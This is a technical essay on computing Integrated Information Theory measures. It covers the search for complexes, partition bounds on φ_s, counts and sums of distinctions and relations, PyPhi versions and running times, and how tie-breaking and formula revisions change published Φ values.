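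The same example shows why a program cannot simply grow a complex one unit at a time. As units are added (A, AB, ABC and so on), intrinsic information rises at every step, but φ_s stays low through ABCD and rises substantially only when E joins and closes the loop. Before then, a partition can always cut off the inputs to the newest unit without touching a strong connection. A program that stopped growing a candidate as soon as φ_s failed to improve would miss the complex.

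Noise can also change which units form a complex, even when the wiring stays the same. In the six-unit network that Mayner and colleagues recomputed, all six units form one complex when a parameter for their reliability exceeds about 0.775. Below that value, the network splits into complexes of two units. The new cap on φ_s does not cause this split, because it affects the result only when the parameter exceeds about 2.84.

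A candidate with a higher φ_s than every candidate it overlaps is a complex, but the recursive procedure can also select a candidate that overlaps a stronger one, if a still stronger one has already eliminated that competitor. Suppose AB has a φ_s of 0.3, BC has 0.4, CD has 0.5, and every other candidate has less than 0.3. The procedure first picks CD, which eliminates BC because they overlap. AB then becomes a complex, even though its φ_s is lower than BC's.

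A rival that lies entirely inside the candidate rules the candidate out unless there is a tie. Anything that overlaps the rival also overlaps the candidate, so whatever eliminates the rival eliminates the candidate too. But when overlapping candidates tie for the highest φ_s, the procedure drops all of them, on the grounds that none is definite, and moves on to the next best. A larger candidate containing them can then still become a complex. This could happen in a highly regular network, where many overlapping groups of units have exactly the same φ_s.

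### Ruling out candidates from the wiring

The wiring diagram alone shows that some candidates have a φ_s of zero. A network is strongly connected if you can get from any unit to any other by following the arrows. If a candidate isn't strongly connected, some unit v has no route to some other unit. Let A be the set containing v and every unit reachable from it. No arrow leads from A to the rest of the candidate, so a partition that severs only connections in that direction severs nothing. The loss, the ratio and φ_s are therefore all zero.

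To check whether a network is strongly connected, an algorithm starts at any unit and follows the connections forwards, then starts there again and follows them backwards. The network is strongly connected if both passes reach every unit. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of units and connections, so an ordinary computer can check a network of a million two-input gates in about a second.

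The test also breaks large searches into smaller ones, because any candidate of two or more units with a positive φ_s must lie within a single strongly connected piece of the network. For 20 units in four loops of five, with only one-way connections from each loop to the next, the test reduces the number of candidates from 1,048,575 to 124 and the number of labelled partitions from 6.3 × 10^18 to 16,092. PyPhi includes a weaker filter that leaves out units with no inputs or no outputs, but it would remove nothing from this network because every unit has both.

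A system can pass the test and still have a φ_s of zero. For example, two units that each receive input from both are strongly connected. Suppose the first turns ON if both were ON, and the second turns ON if at least one was. When both are ON, the second will stay ON whatever the first does, so severing the connection from the first to the second makes no difference and φ_s is zero.

### What a single partition can establish

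For candidates that pass the test, one well-chosen partition still gives an upper bound on φ_s, although φ_s can exceed the loss from that partition. In the copying ring, for example, cutting the connections from one half to the other loses 1 ibit, yet φ_s is 2 ibits. This is possible because the minimum partition is the one with the lowest ratio, and its loss before division may be larger than another partition's.

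The ratio itself does give a bound. Let r be the ratio for the partition tried. The minimum partition's ratio is at most r, and its normaliser is at most n(n − 1), the number of possible connections between n different units. Since φ_s is that ratio multiplied by that normaliser,

φ_s ≤ n(n − 1) × r.

Suppose a partition divides 20 units into two halves and cuts the connections from one half to the other, losing 1 ibit. The normaliser is 10 × 10 = 100, so r is 0.01, and φ_s is at most 380 × 0.01 = 3.8. For a given loss, balanced cuts give the tightest bounds. If cutting the inputs to a single unit loses 1 ibit, the normaliser is 19 and the bound is 20. If cutting the connections between the halves in both directions loses 1 ibit, the normaliser is 200 and the bound is 1.9.

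In many cases φ_s can be bounded without the probabilities. Each existing connection that a partition cuts adds at most 1 ibit to the loss, and absent connections add nothing, so the loss in ibits cannot exceed the number of existing connections cut. If three connections lead from one half of a network to the other, φ_s is below 12 however many units the halves contain. These bounds also hold under the current definition of φ_s, because the new cap can only lower the value.

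There is no comparable shortcut for showing that φ_s is high. To prove that it is at least 4, one must show that no partition with a loss below 4 has the lowest ratio, and any unexamined partition could be the exception. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) proves that a certain ring of units is a complex. One cut was enough to bound each smaller candidate, but the whole ring required a classification of all cuts that damage three units or fewer. Mayeux also reports that his program had earlier made the mistake of searching only partitions up to a certain level of damage. The true minimum partition can lie above such a limit, because a very damaging partition may still have the lowest ratio. Fast methods for finding minimum partitions exist for some other measures of integration, but they rely on mathematical properties of those measures.

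It is much easier to show that a large system is not a complex than to show that it is one. Suppose a balanced one-way cut through 20 units loses 0.1 ibits, which limits the φ_s of the whole to 0.38, and two of the units copy each other's states with 77% reliability. A pair has only three distinct cuts, and checking them gives a φ_s of about 0.74 under the current definition. As long as the pair is not tied with an overlapping candidate, these four cuts, one of the whole and three of the pair, are enough to show that the 20 units together are not a complex. Proving that they are a complex would require accounting for all 1.36 × 10^18 distinct cuts of the whole, and then finding an upper bound for each of the 1,048,574 smaller candidates.

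## Counting distinctions and relations

Once the search has found a complex, the next step is to unfold its cause–effect structure. Distinctions come from testing subsets of units against one another, and the number of possible distinctions grows exponentially with the number of units. Relations come from sets of distinctions, and the number of possible relations grows doubly exponentially. However, a short formula gives the sum of all the relations' values without listing them, so computing Φ takes far less work than writing out the structure.

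### Testing mechanisms against purviews

In a complex of n units, any of the 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets can be a mechanism. Each mechanism has 2^n − 1 possible purviews on the cause side and as many on the effect side. Six units therefore give 63 × 63 × 2 = 7,938 mechanism–purview pairs, and ten units give about 2.1 million.

The test of an effect purview starts with the probability of each purview unit's next state given the mechanism's current state, averaged over all states of the units outside the mechanism. The probability of a joint state is the product of these probabilities. Without this step, correlations caused by an outside unit that feeds two purview units would be attributed to the mechanism. The purview state with the most intrinsic information then stays fixed while the partitions vary, and the loss from each partition is calculated with the same formula as for a whole system,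 using these product probabilities.

A partition of this kind sorts the mechanism's units and the purview's units into parts and severs every connection between different parts. It needs no labels for direction, because all the connections run from the mechanism to its effect (or from the cause to the mechanism). Albantakis and colleagues add the rule that no part may contain the whole mechanism and any of the purview, since that would leave the mechanism undivided. A single-unit mechanism therefore has only one cut, which severs every connection. A two-unit mechanism with a two-unit purview has nine distinct cuts, and a six-unit mechanism with a six-unit purview has 1,444,149.

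| Units | Mechanisms | Mechanism–purview pairs | Distinct cuts, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 98 | 890 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,922 | 609,722 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,938 | 21,104,202 |
| 8 | 255 | 130,050 | 4.5 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,093,058 | 1.9 × 10^14 |

Finding the complexes in a ten-unit network requires testing at most about 149 million labelled partitions, so unfolding a ten-unit complex can take more than a million times as many tests as finding it.

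The table gives the worst case. A program can drop a pair as soon as it finds one cut that makes no difference, and the wiring often reveals such a cut. Suppose C copies A and D copies B. The pair AB determines the next states of C and D, but only because A determines one and B the other. Separating A and C from B and D severs no connection, so AB has no irreducible effect on C and D together. Suppose instead that C turns ON when exactly one of A and B is ON. If you know the state of only one of them, C's chance of turning ON is still 50%, but if you know both, you know C's next state. Every cut loses 1 ibit, so AB has an irreducible effect on C that neither unit has alone.

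### The congruence filter

A mechanism that passes these tests is only a candidate distinction, because its cause and effect must also agree with those of the whole complex. The proponents call this requirement congruence. They argue that every experience is specific, so a component that specifies a different state cannot belong to it.

The check is trivial, but it saves no searching, because a program must find a mechanism's strongest cause and effect before it can compare them with those of the whole system. If the strongest effect disagrees, the mechanism contributes nothing, even if a slightly weaker effect agrees. Exact ties between states of the same purview are an exception, because the theory's rule is to use the state that agrees.

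The filter does simplify relations. All surviving causes match the complex's cause state, so any two that include the same unit specify the same state for it. The same goes for effects. A cause and an effect can specify different states for a unit only if that unit's state differs between the complex's cause state and its effect state.

### The ceiling on relations

Any set of distinctions that share a unit in the same state forms a relation, and *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) calls the set of shared units the relation purview. A single distinction whose cause and effect overlap forms a self-relation. If all 2^n − 1 mechanisms in a system of n units formed distinctions and every set of distinctions overlapped, there would be 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations.

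| Units | Possible distinctions | Ceiling on relations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 × 10^9 |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 7 | 127 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 8 | 255 | 5.8 × 10^76 |
| 9 | 511 | 6.7 × 10^153 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.0 × 10^307 |

Adding one unit roughly doubles the number of possible distinctions, so that number grows exponentially. The maximum number of relations grows much faster, because each added unit squares it and then doubles the result. With nine units, this maximum is far above the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10^80.

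Doubly exponential growth is an upper bound, and one family of networks can stay far below it. Mayeux studied a ring in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours, so it turns ON when an odd number of the three are ON. He expected the ring's Φ to grow doubly exponentially and had built a large formal proof towards that result before he found that the conjecture was false. Only unbroken arcs of at least three units form distinctions. A ring of N units has N(N − 3) + 1 such arcs, so a ring of 20 units has 341 distinctions out of a possible 1,048,575. These can have at most 2^341 − 1 relations among them, or about 4.5 × 10^102. That is still too many to list, but the general upper bound for 20 units has more than 315,000 digits.

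*Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) distinguishes a relation's degree, the number of distinctions it binds, from its faces, the particular ways those distinctions overlap. For example, the cause of one distinction may overlap with the effect of another. Each distinction can take part through its cause, its effect or both, so a relation among h distinctions can have up to 3^h faces. In the two-unit complex aB, the relation between the distinctions of a and aB has all nine possible faces because all four purviews include "B OFF". A full description of a structure with D distinctions could contain up to 4^D − 2D − 1 faces, which is about 7 × 10^13 for 23 distinctions.

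### Three networks

Albantakis and colleagues computed the structures of several small complexes, whose Φ values differ enormously.

| Complex | Distinctions | Relations | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-unit copying ring | 6 of 63 | 4 | 7.65 |
| Five-unit network | 23 of 31 | 13,740 | 22.26 |
| Six-unit lattice | 27 of 63 | over 1.5 million | 11,452 |

The ring can be checked by hand. Each unit copies the one before it with probability 0.982. A mechanism of two or more units always splits into single units with separate causes and effects, so only the six single units form distinctions. Each one specifies the previous unit as its cause and the next unit as its effect, and its φ_d is 0.982 × log₂(0.982 / 0.5), or 0.956. The six together contribute 5.74 ibits.

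Two distinctions in the ring can be related only if their units are two places apart, such as A and C, since B is then the effect of one and the cause of the other. In the analysed state, A is ON and the other five units are OFF. A therefore specifies that B is ON, while C specifies that B is OFF, so they are unrelated. E and A are unrelated too, because they specify opposite states for F. The other four pairs are related because both units specify the same state for the unit between them. Each relation covers one of the two units in a distinction's purviews, so its φ_r is half of 0.956. The four relations add 1.91 ibits, which brings Φ to 7.65. If A were OFF too, all six pairs would be related and Φ would be 8.61, with the same wiring and six distinctions.

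The lattice has as many units as the ring, but its units have different input–output functions and partly overlapping inputs and outputs. Many groups of units therefore have causes and effects that their members lack individually. Nearly all of the lattice's Φ of 11,452 ibits comes from relations. A distinction's φ_d cannot exceed the number of possible connections between its mechanism and a purview, which is at most 36 here, so the 27 distinctions contribute at most 972 ibits. Yet only about 1% of the possible sets of these distinctions are related.

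The figures are sensitive to small changes in the list of distinctions. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues reported 21 distinctions, 4,760 relations and a Φ of 10.79 for the five-unit network, and 24 distinctions, over 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747 for the lattice. In the published version, the five-unit network has two more distinctions, almost three times as many relations and twice the Φ. Albantakis and colleagues changed their treatment of background units between the two versions, but that cannot explain the difference, because in both examples the complex is the whole network, which leaves no background units.

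The revision reversed the direction of one result. In the preprint, switching unit E of the five-unit network from ON to OFF increased the number of relations and raised Φ. In the published version, the same switch reduces both, while the number of distinctions stays at 23. If an experimenter instead fixes E OFF so it can no longer change, E is no longer part of the complex. The remaining four units have 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35.

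A cause–effect structure belongs to a single state of a complex, so covering all the states of a ten-unit complex takes up to 1,024 separate unfoldings. The 2024 paper *Shannon information and integrated information* defines a complex's differentiation capacity as an upper bound on the summed φ values of all the unique distinctions and relations the complex can have across all its states.

### Adding up relations without listing them

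An appendix to the preprint by Albantakis and colleagues derives the sum of all the φ_r values directly from the list of distinctions. The derivation starts from the formula for one relation among two or more distinctions:

φ_r = (number of shared unit-states) × (lowest ratio r among the distinctions)

A unit-state is a unit together with a state, such as "B OFF". The ratio r of a distinction is its φ_d divided by the number of different unit-states in its cause and effect purviews combined. A unit-state is shared exactly when every distinction in the relation includes it in its cause purview, its effect purview, or both. The official definition finds the shared unit-states by going through all the relation's faces, but this simpler check gives the same result.

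A relation whose distinctions share three unit-states has a φ_r of three times its lowest ratio, which is the same as counting that ratio once for each shared unit-state. The sum of φ_r over all relations can therefore be split into one smaller sum per unit-state, which adds up the lowest ratio of every set of two or more distinctions that include that unit-state.

Sorting solves that smaller problem. Suppose m distinctions include the unit-state, with ratios r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_m. The ratio r₁ is the lowest in every set that contains the first distinction. Such a set needs at least one of the other m − 1 distinctions, which leaves 2^(m−1) − 1 possibilities. The ratio r₂ is the lowest in every set that contains the second distinction but not the first, and there are 2^(m−2) − 1 of those. In general, the total for one unit-state is

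r₁ × (2^(m−1) − 1) + r₂ × (2^(m−2) − 1) + … + r_m × (2^0 − 1)

and the last term is always zero, because the distinction with the highest ratio is never the weakest member of a set.

For three distinctions with ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 3, 1 and 0, so the total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Listing the relations confirms this:

| Distinctions in the relation | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 |
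| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 |

Self-relations need a separate step, but each distinction has at most one. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give its value as r multiplied by the number of unit-states that the distinction's cause and effect share. Φ is the sum of these values, the values of the other relations and the φ_d values. A ten-unit complex has at most 20 unit-states (ten in the cause state and ten in the effect state) and at most 1,023 distinctions for each. The whole sum therefore has at most about 20,000 terms, even if there are close to 9 × 10^307 relations.

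A relation that shares two unit-states would appear in two of the lists, so the preprint counts relations by inclusion–exclusion, the standard method for counting things that belong to overlapping groups. For each set o of unit-states, let m(o) be the number of distinctions that include all of o. The number of ways to choose two or more of those distinctions is 2^m(o) − m(o) − 1. The method adds these numbers for single unit-states, subtracts them for pairs, adds them for triples, and so on.

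The formula can be tested on a published example with six effects, on the single units a, b and c, the pairs ab and bc, and the triple abc. Three of the effects include a, four include b and three include c, which gives 4 + 11 + 4 = 19 relations. This sum counts the relation between ab and abc twice, because they share both a and b, and it counts the relation between bc and abc twice for the same reason. Subtracting 2 leaves 17, which matches the published count of ten relations of two effects, six of three and one of four. For ten units, the formula has at most about a million terms, most of which are zero in a sparse structure.

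### How exact the list has to be

The formula gives the weakest distinctions the most weight. Suppose 20 distinctions share a unit-state, and a calculation misses another with a ratio of 0.001. That distinction would be the weakest member of 1,048,575 relations, and including it would add about 1,049 ibits to Φ. If 50 distinctions shared the unit-state, a missed one with a ratio of 10^−12 would add about 1,126 ibits. When a ratio is that small, it can be hard to tell an irreducible mechanism from a rounding error, so an approximate list of distinctions may give a Φ far from the correct value.

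Missing a strong distinction also matters, because adding one with the highest ratio more than doubles the total for every unit-state in its purview. If a fourth distinction with a ratio of 0.5 joins the three in the example, the total rises from 0.5 to 1.7. The total would be the same if the new ratio were 5 or 500, because the strongest member of a relation never determines its φ_r. A larger purview puts a distinction on more of the lists. Accordingly, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi find that purview size affects the sum over relations much more than the φ_d values do.

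A mechanism may also have two purviews with the same φ, and Φ can depend on which one goes into the list. Albantakis and colleagues resolve such ties by choosing whichever purview makes Φ largest, which they expect will generally favour larger purviews. But the choices interact, because a purview's relations depend on the purviews of the other distinctions. If 20 mechanisms each have two tied purviews, there are 1,048,576 possible lists to compare. Ties are most common in symmetrical networks, such as the regular grids that IIT's proponents expect to have very high Φ. Mayeux's proof avoids the problem by using only distinctions that belong to the list however the ties are resolved.

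### Knowing Φ without having the structure

Φ represents only the quantity of an experience. For its quality, Albantakis and colleagues want a one-to-one correspondence between how the experience feels and the structure formed by its distinctions and relations. The formula for the sum does not produce that structure. If 40 distinctions share a unit-state, there are at least 1.1 × 10^12 relations, and if 100 do, there are at least 1.3 × 10^30. A complex of seven units has enough mechanisms for 100 distinctions. Even for five and six units, Albantakis and colleagues draw only the faces of relations that bind two or three distinctions.

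The relations arguably don't need to be written out, because the list of distinctions already contains all the information. A quick comparison of the purviews in any set of distinctions shows whether the distinctions are related, over which units and how strongly. The list is also short, since each entry needs only a mechanism, two purviews and a φ_d, and the states can be read off from the complex's own cause and effect states. For ten units, the full list of 1,023 distinctions would fit in about 12 kilobytes.

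This seems right, but the same argument applies to the TPM and the current state, which determine the distinctions and so also contain all the information. It also applies to a wiring diagram with a rule for each unit, which IIT's proponents would not accept as a description of what an experience is like. If they did, there would be no reason to unfold anything. So a good description has to both determine the structure and make its properties reasonably easy to find.

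The list of distinctions can answer many questions of this kind, as the six effects in the counting example show. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a system with effects on a, b, c and abc can pick out the three units singly and together, but cannot put them in order. Adding ab and bc, but not ac, gives a sequence with b in the middle. They say that the order becomes apparent through the 17 relations, but one can see it just as well from the six purviews.

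The list also makes it easy to measure parts of a structure. The theory's proponents call a sub-structure made up of some of the distinctions and relations a Φ-fold. The simplest kind consists of one distinction and all the relations that involve it. Its total φ is Φ computed with the distinction minus Φ computed without it, because removing a distinction does not change the φ_r of any relation among the others. The same subtraction works for a group of distinctions, such as all those whose mechanisms include a particular unit.

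Finding the parts that matter is much harder when nobody has specified them in advance. Albantakis and colleagues identify a content of experience, such as an object, with a set of highly interrelated distinctions, whichever units specify them. Scoring any one set takes little computation given the list of distinctions, but 27 distinctions have more than 134 million non-empty subsets, and 100 have about 1.3 × 10^30. Comparing two experiences is similarly difficult. Albantakis and colleagues expect similar experiences to have similar structures, so they need a measure of similarity that uses only the distinctions, or at least does not require going through every relation.

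People could not check a complete list of relations by introspection anyway. In a note to the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues say that the things people can single out in experience, such as a spot or a book, correspond to large bundles of distinctions and relations. They argue that attention can pick out groups of units but not individual relations. Their explanations of particular experiences therefore use general patterns, as in the account of why space feels extended. *Why does time feel the way it does?* likewise isolates Φ-folds within a larger structure. Such explanations require knowing what kinds of overlap a type of wiring produces, which can be worked out from the distinctions alone.

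So I would count the list as an adequate description of the structure, though one that leaves a lot of analysis to do.

The bigger obstacle is the number of distinctions. A densely connected complex of 40 units could have 1.1 × 10^12 distinctions, and one of 100 units could have 1.3 × 10^30, each requiring its own search over purviews and partitions. Short lists are possible for large systems if someone can prove which mechanisms are irreducible. Mayeux's ring would have only 997,001 distinctions at 1,000 units, and their mechanisms are all arcs, so one sentence is enough to specify them.

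## Exact computation: software, system sizes and running time

Researchers usually use PyPhi to compute a network's exact distinctions. Mayeux writes that nearly every current structural insight about integrated information began with exact calculations on small systems, and that such calculations stop at roughly a dozen units. PyPhi is efficient in several respects, but it cannot handle systems much larger than that. Some of the obstacles come from how PyPhi searches, and others would limit any program.

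### How PyPhi works

*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the program as it worked for IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory. The user supplies a TPM and a current state, and can add a connectivity matrix, a table of ones and zeros showing which units connect to which. Without the matrix, the program assumes that any unit may affect any other, which is slower but avoids the errors that can result when a matrix omits a real connection. The 2018 program accepts only two-state units, but *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* extends the calculation to units with more states.

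PyPhi first splits the TPM into a small table for each unit, covering only that unit's inputs. It then uses these tables to compute repertoires, which are probability distributions over the states of a purview, given the mechanism's current state. In one three-unit example, unit A is ON, which rules out the two past states in which B and C were both OFF and leaves the other six equally likely.

The computation uses the same repertoires repeatedly. When a partition splits a mechanism and its purview into parts, the new distribution is the product of the parts' repertoires, and each part is a smaller mechanism with a smaller purview. The possible partitions far outnumber the mechanism–purview pairs, so computing each repertoire once and storing it saves time, and PyPhi does this by default.

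Storage also becomes a problem. For n densely connected units, the cause repertoires contain about 6^n numbers, and so do the effect repertoires. At eight bytes per number, the two sets together take up about 1 gigabyte for ten units, 35 gigabytes for twelve and 7.5 terabytes for fifteen. PyPhi's developer guide warns that large networks can fill a computer's memory in this way. By default, PyPhi's caches may use at most half of the memory.

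The program also uses the wiring to reduce computation. It leaves out units without inputs or outputs, discards any candidate system that is not strongly connected, and skips any mechanism–purview pair that it can identify as reducible from the wiring, without computing a repertoire. Another setting stops the analysis of a system as soon as the program finds that the system is reducible.

The remaining work can run in parallel, since testing one partition does not depend on the result of another. The development version has separate switches for spreading the work on mechanisms, partitions and candidate systems over several processor cores. Small jobs stay on one core because splitting them up would take longer than running them.

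### Running time under IIT 3.0

Mayner and colleagues estimate that the worst-case running time for n units grows in proportion to n × 53^n, so each added unit multiplies it by more than 53. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. They also timed the program on 32 cores, using rings of noisy majority gates with connections in both directions. Three gates took about a second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours.

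Between five and seven gates, the time grew about 620-fold, or 25-fold per gate. This is well below the worst case, but it still suggests that the stated limit is optimistic for such a ring:

| Gates | At 25-fold growth | At worst-case growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 days | 6.9 days |
| 10 | 4.8 years | 67 years |
| 12 | 3,000 years | 225,000 years |

These estimates are extrapolated from two timings and could be quite inaccurate. Still, ten or twelve units can only be practical where missing connections, or mechanisms found early to be reducible, remove most of the work. Mayner and colleagues say that running times vary substantially with the network. The PyPhi documentation page *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, which reproduces the 2014 paper's examples, leaves out five units of a twelve-unit network because the full TPM is "very large".

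Much of the computation was needed because of how IIT 3.0 defined Φ. Φ measured how much the least damaging cut changed the entire cause–effect structure, and candidate systems were compared by that value. The program therefore had to derive a structure for every candidate, and another for every cut of that candidate. A system of ten units could require up to 58,025 structures.

Computing the older distance between two distributions also takes many steps, on the order of n × 2^(3n) for a purview of n units, or about 10^10 for ten units. For effects, PyPhi avoids this by adding up separate distances for the individual units, but that shortcut does not work for causes.

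### What IIT 4.0 changed

IIT 4.0 chooses among candidate systems by φ_s, which can be computed without any distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues unfold the structure only after identifying the complex, so one unfolding replaces the 58,025. Each comparison also uses the probability of a single state instead of a whole distribution.

This extended the reach of exact calculation less than one might expect, because IIT 4.0 also has many more partitions to test. IIT 3.0 divided a mechanism and its purview into two parts, whereas IIT 4.0 allows any number. Even with only two-part divisions, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) judged in *Computing Integrated Information* that sets of more than about 15 to 20 variables were hard to handle. A ten-unit mechanism with a ten-unit purview has 20 variables and 524,287 two-part divisions.

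Counting all the mechanism-level partitions in both versions gives the following worst-case totals:

| Units | Structures to derive, IIT 3.0 | Partitions to test, IIT 3.0 | Partitions to test, IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 211 | 2.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 6 | 665 | 45 million | 21 million |
| 8 | 6,305 | 1.7 × 10^10 | 4.5 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 58,025 | 6.1 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^14 |

The IIT 4.0 column assumes that all the units form one complex. For up to six units, IIT 4.0 needs fewer tests than the earlier version. By eight units it needs more, and by ten about 30 times as many, although each test takes less computation.

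The change clearly helps anyone who only wants to know where the complexes are. In a ten-unit network, at a million tests per second, finding them takes minutes, whereas unfolding the whole ten-unit complex could take six years. Under IIT 3.0, finding the complexes required most of the computation needed to unfold them.

### Two versions of the program

The usual command for installing PyPhi still installs software that implements the older theory. The packaged release is version 1.2.0, which Safety's *Pyphi*, a page on a package-tracking service, dates to 21 June 2019. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyphi* still listed it first in June 2026. According to PyPhi's README in July 2026, the packaged 1.x line implements IIT 3.0, and using IIT 4.0 requires installing the unfinished 2.0 line from the code repository.

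Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, used build 2.1.dev1707 from that repository. Development had evidently moved past 2.0 by October, but "dev" marks a build between releases, so this does not show that a finished version 2.0 exists.

Most published IIT 4.0 values depend on PyPhi's development code or its predecessors. According to the PyPhi developer guide in March 2026, the project had "not been carefully maintained recently", and code for the two versions of the theory was mixed together. The guide reported about 460 test functions but listed tests of complete IIT 4.0 calculations among those still needed. Work then sped up, and the number of recorded changes in the repository rose from 4,791 in an archived April copy of PyPhi's page to 6,192 by July.

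Tanabe's results are reassuring on one point. He derived a formula for the φ_s of a ring of n units in which each copies its neighbour with reliability η:

φ_s = min{ 2η^n × log₂(2η), −n × log₂ η }

He then compared it with PyPhi's output for rings of two to five units, and the two agreed to within about 10^−15. The comparison covers only the calculation of φ_s for a simple family of networks. There seem to be no published timings for the IIT 4.0 code comparable to those from 2018.

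### The largest exact results

"Exact" covers several different achievements, and the largest numbers of units go with the narrowest questions.

| Source | Units | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayner and colleagues | 7 | Complex and Φ under IIT 3.0 |
| Albantakis and colleagues | 6 | Full list of distinctions and Φ under IIT 4.0 |
| Marshall and colleagues | 8 | All complexes, from 255 candidates |
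| Tanabe | 8 | Minimum partition of a copying ring |
| Mayeux | 13 | Which mechanisms form distinctions in one ring |

Mayeux checked every mechanism in his exclusive-or rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units, the largest of which has 8,192 subsets (counting the empty one). He found 41, 71, 89 and 131 distinctions respectively, and an independent exact program gave the same counts. He tested irreducibility with a shortcut that works for these rings, checking how the three-unit windows read by a mechanism's members overlap, instead of doing a general search through purviews and partitions. At 13 units, a general search would have to cover about 134 million mechanism–purview pairs, each with its own partitions.

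Mayeux's earlier search gave him what he calls a false landscape because it left out the more damaging partitions, which can make the computed values too low. For instance, a program that ignored every partition damaging more than three units could never report a φ_s above 3, but Mayeux's rings have a φ_s of at least 4.

Researchers can compute Φ for large numbers of smaller networks. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* covers 2,032 random networks of three to six units, in 61,224 states, under IIT 3.0. Mean Φ rose from 0.015 for three units to 0.386 for six. This range of sizes is too narrow to show how Φ grows in larger networks. Mayeux points out that designs whose Φ eventually grows at very different rates can look nearly the same at computable sizes, because networks that small cannot contain the structures responsible for rapid growth.

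Long recordings of brain activity take little more computation than short ones, because Φ depends only on the TPM and the current state. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* computes Φ once for each possible state of the system, assigns the result to every moment when the system was in that state, and averages over time. With five units there are 32 states to unfold, however long the recording is. Mayner and colleagues caution that a TPM estimated from observed activity, such as an electrical recording from the scalp, may not satisfy the program's assumptions about memory and independence. Even an exact calculation from such a TPM may therefore give the wrong Φ for the recorded system.

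### How conventions change exact results

Some choices that a program has to make do not affect φ. In reproducing one example from the 2014 paper, PyPhi selects a different minimum partition from the published one, but both give the same φ of 0.5. According to the documentation, the choice between them is "left undefined".

Tied purviews matter more, because the choice between them affects which distinctions overlap. A program that replaces its current best purview only when it finds a higher φ will keep the first of two tied purviews, while one that also replaces it when φ is equal will keep the second. The cause–effect structure could then depend on the arbitrary order in which a programmer listed the units.

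Explicit rules avoid this, but the rules have changed. *Causal Composition* used a modified PyPhi from March 2019, set to pick the smallest of the tied purviews. Albantakis and colleagues now pick the one that makes Φ largest. A PyPhi configuration file for IIT 4.0 has separate settings for ties between states, partitions and purviews. The purview setting ranks purviews by φ, which by itself cannot separate two with the same φ.

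Whether two values count as tied depends on rounding. By default, PyPhi compares φ values to 13 decimal places and treats anything smaller as zero. This can be too coarse, because weak distinctions can contribute heavily to Φ. If 60 distinctions share a unit-state, discarding a 61st with a ratio of 10^−14 removes about 11,500 ibits. This is possible in principle with six units, which have 63 possible mechanisms.

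Whether a complex exists can even depend on the conventions used. In an example from the 2014 paper, units D and E form a small complex. PyPhi's developers later changed the program to hold background units in their current states only, and no longer consider their previous states. The network is the same, but according to the PyPhi documentation, the complex DE "no longer exists". IIT 4.0 then changed the treatment of the background again.

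The largest recent change comes from the revision by Mayner and colleagues, which limits φ_s according to the real alternatives a system still has. Tanabe's build of PyPhi offers the 2023 and revised formulas as separate options. For two units that copy each other with perfect reliability, the 2023 formula gives a φ_s of 2 ibits, the maximum for such a pair at any reliability, while the revised formula gives zero. Under the revised formula, the pair's φ_s peaks at 0.75, when each unit copies correctly about 77% of the time.

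The six-unit copying ring that Albantakis and colleagues analysed is affected almost as strongly. With the same wiring and noise, the revised formula lowers its φ_s from 1.74 to about 0.16. The ring is still a complex, because no smaller set of its units contains a loop. In networks with several candidates, a change of this size could easily give a different candidate the highest φ_s. So a published φ_s or Φ means little without the formula, the settings and the exact version of the code. *Causal Composition* supplies all of these, including the identifier of the code revision.

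### Is the barrier inherent?

Printing a doubly exponential list of relations takes at least doubly exponential time. But the list of distinctions has at most 2^n − 1 entries, and a program can compute Φ, a single number, from that list without going through the relations.

For these shorter outputs, the answer depends on whether the input is taken to be the number of units, n, or the TPM, whose length grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists usually measure running time against the length of the input. Since 53 is about 2^5.7, a running time of 53^n is roughly the number of states, 2^n, raised to the power 5.7. The 2018 algorithm therefore runs in time polynomial in the length of the TPM.

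The partitions in IIT 4.0 need not break this pattern, even though their number grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states. A program can avoid going through them one at a time by using dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

This works for φ_s because the logarithm turns products into sums, so the loss from a partition is a sum over units. Each unit's term depends only on which inputs the unit loses. Let A be the set of units in parts that lose only their inputs. For any other unit, the lost inputs depend on A, the unit's own part and that part's label, but not on how the partition divides the rest of the network.

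So the program can fix A and build up the rest of the partition one part at a time. Suppose it has found two ways to divide the same five units, with the same normaliser. Later parts will add the same loss to both, so it can discard the division with the greater loss. It divides the units in A by the same method. At the end, it has the smallest loss for each possible normaliser, from which it can calculate the lowest ratio and φ_s. If ratios tie, the largest normaliser gives the right value.

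At any point, each unit is in A, has already been divided, is in the part being added, or remains to be divided. That makes 4^n combinations, with at most n(n − 1) normalisers for each. For ten units, the procedure saves nothing. For 20, it takes about 4 × 10^14 steps on each of the cause and effect sides, while there are 1.36 × 10^18 distinct cuts. At a million steps per second, one side would take 13 years, whereas checking every cut would take 43,000 years. Repeating the procedure for every candidate involves roughly 5^n combinations.

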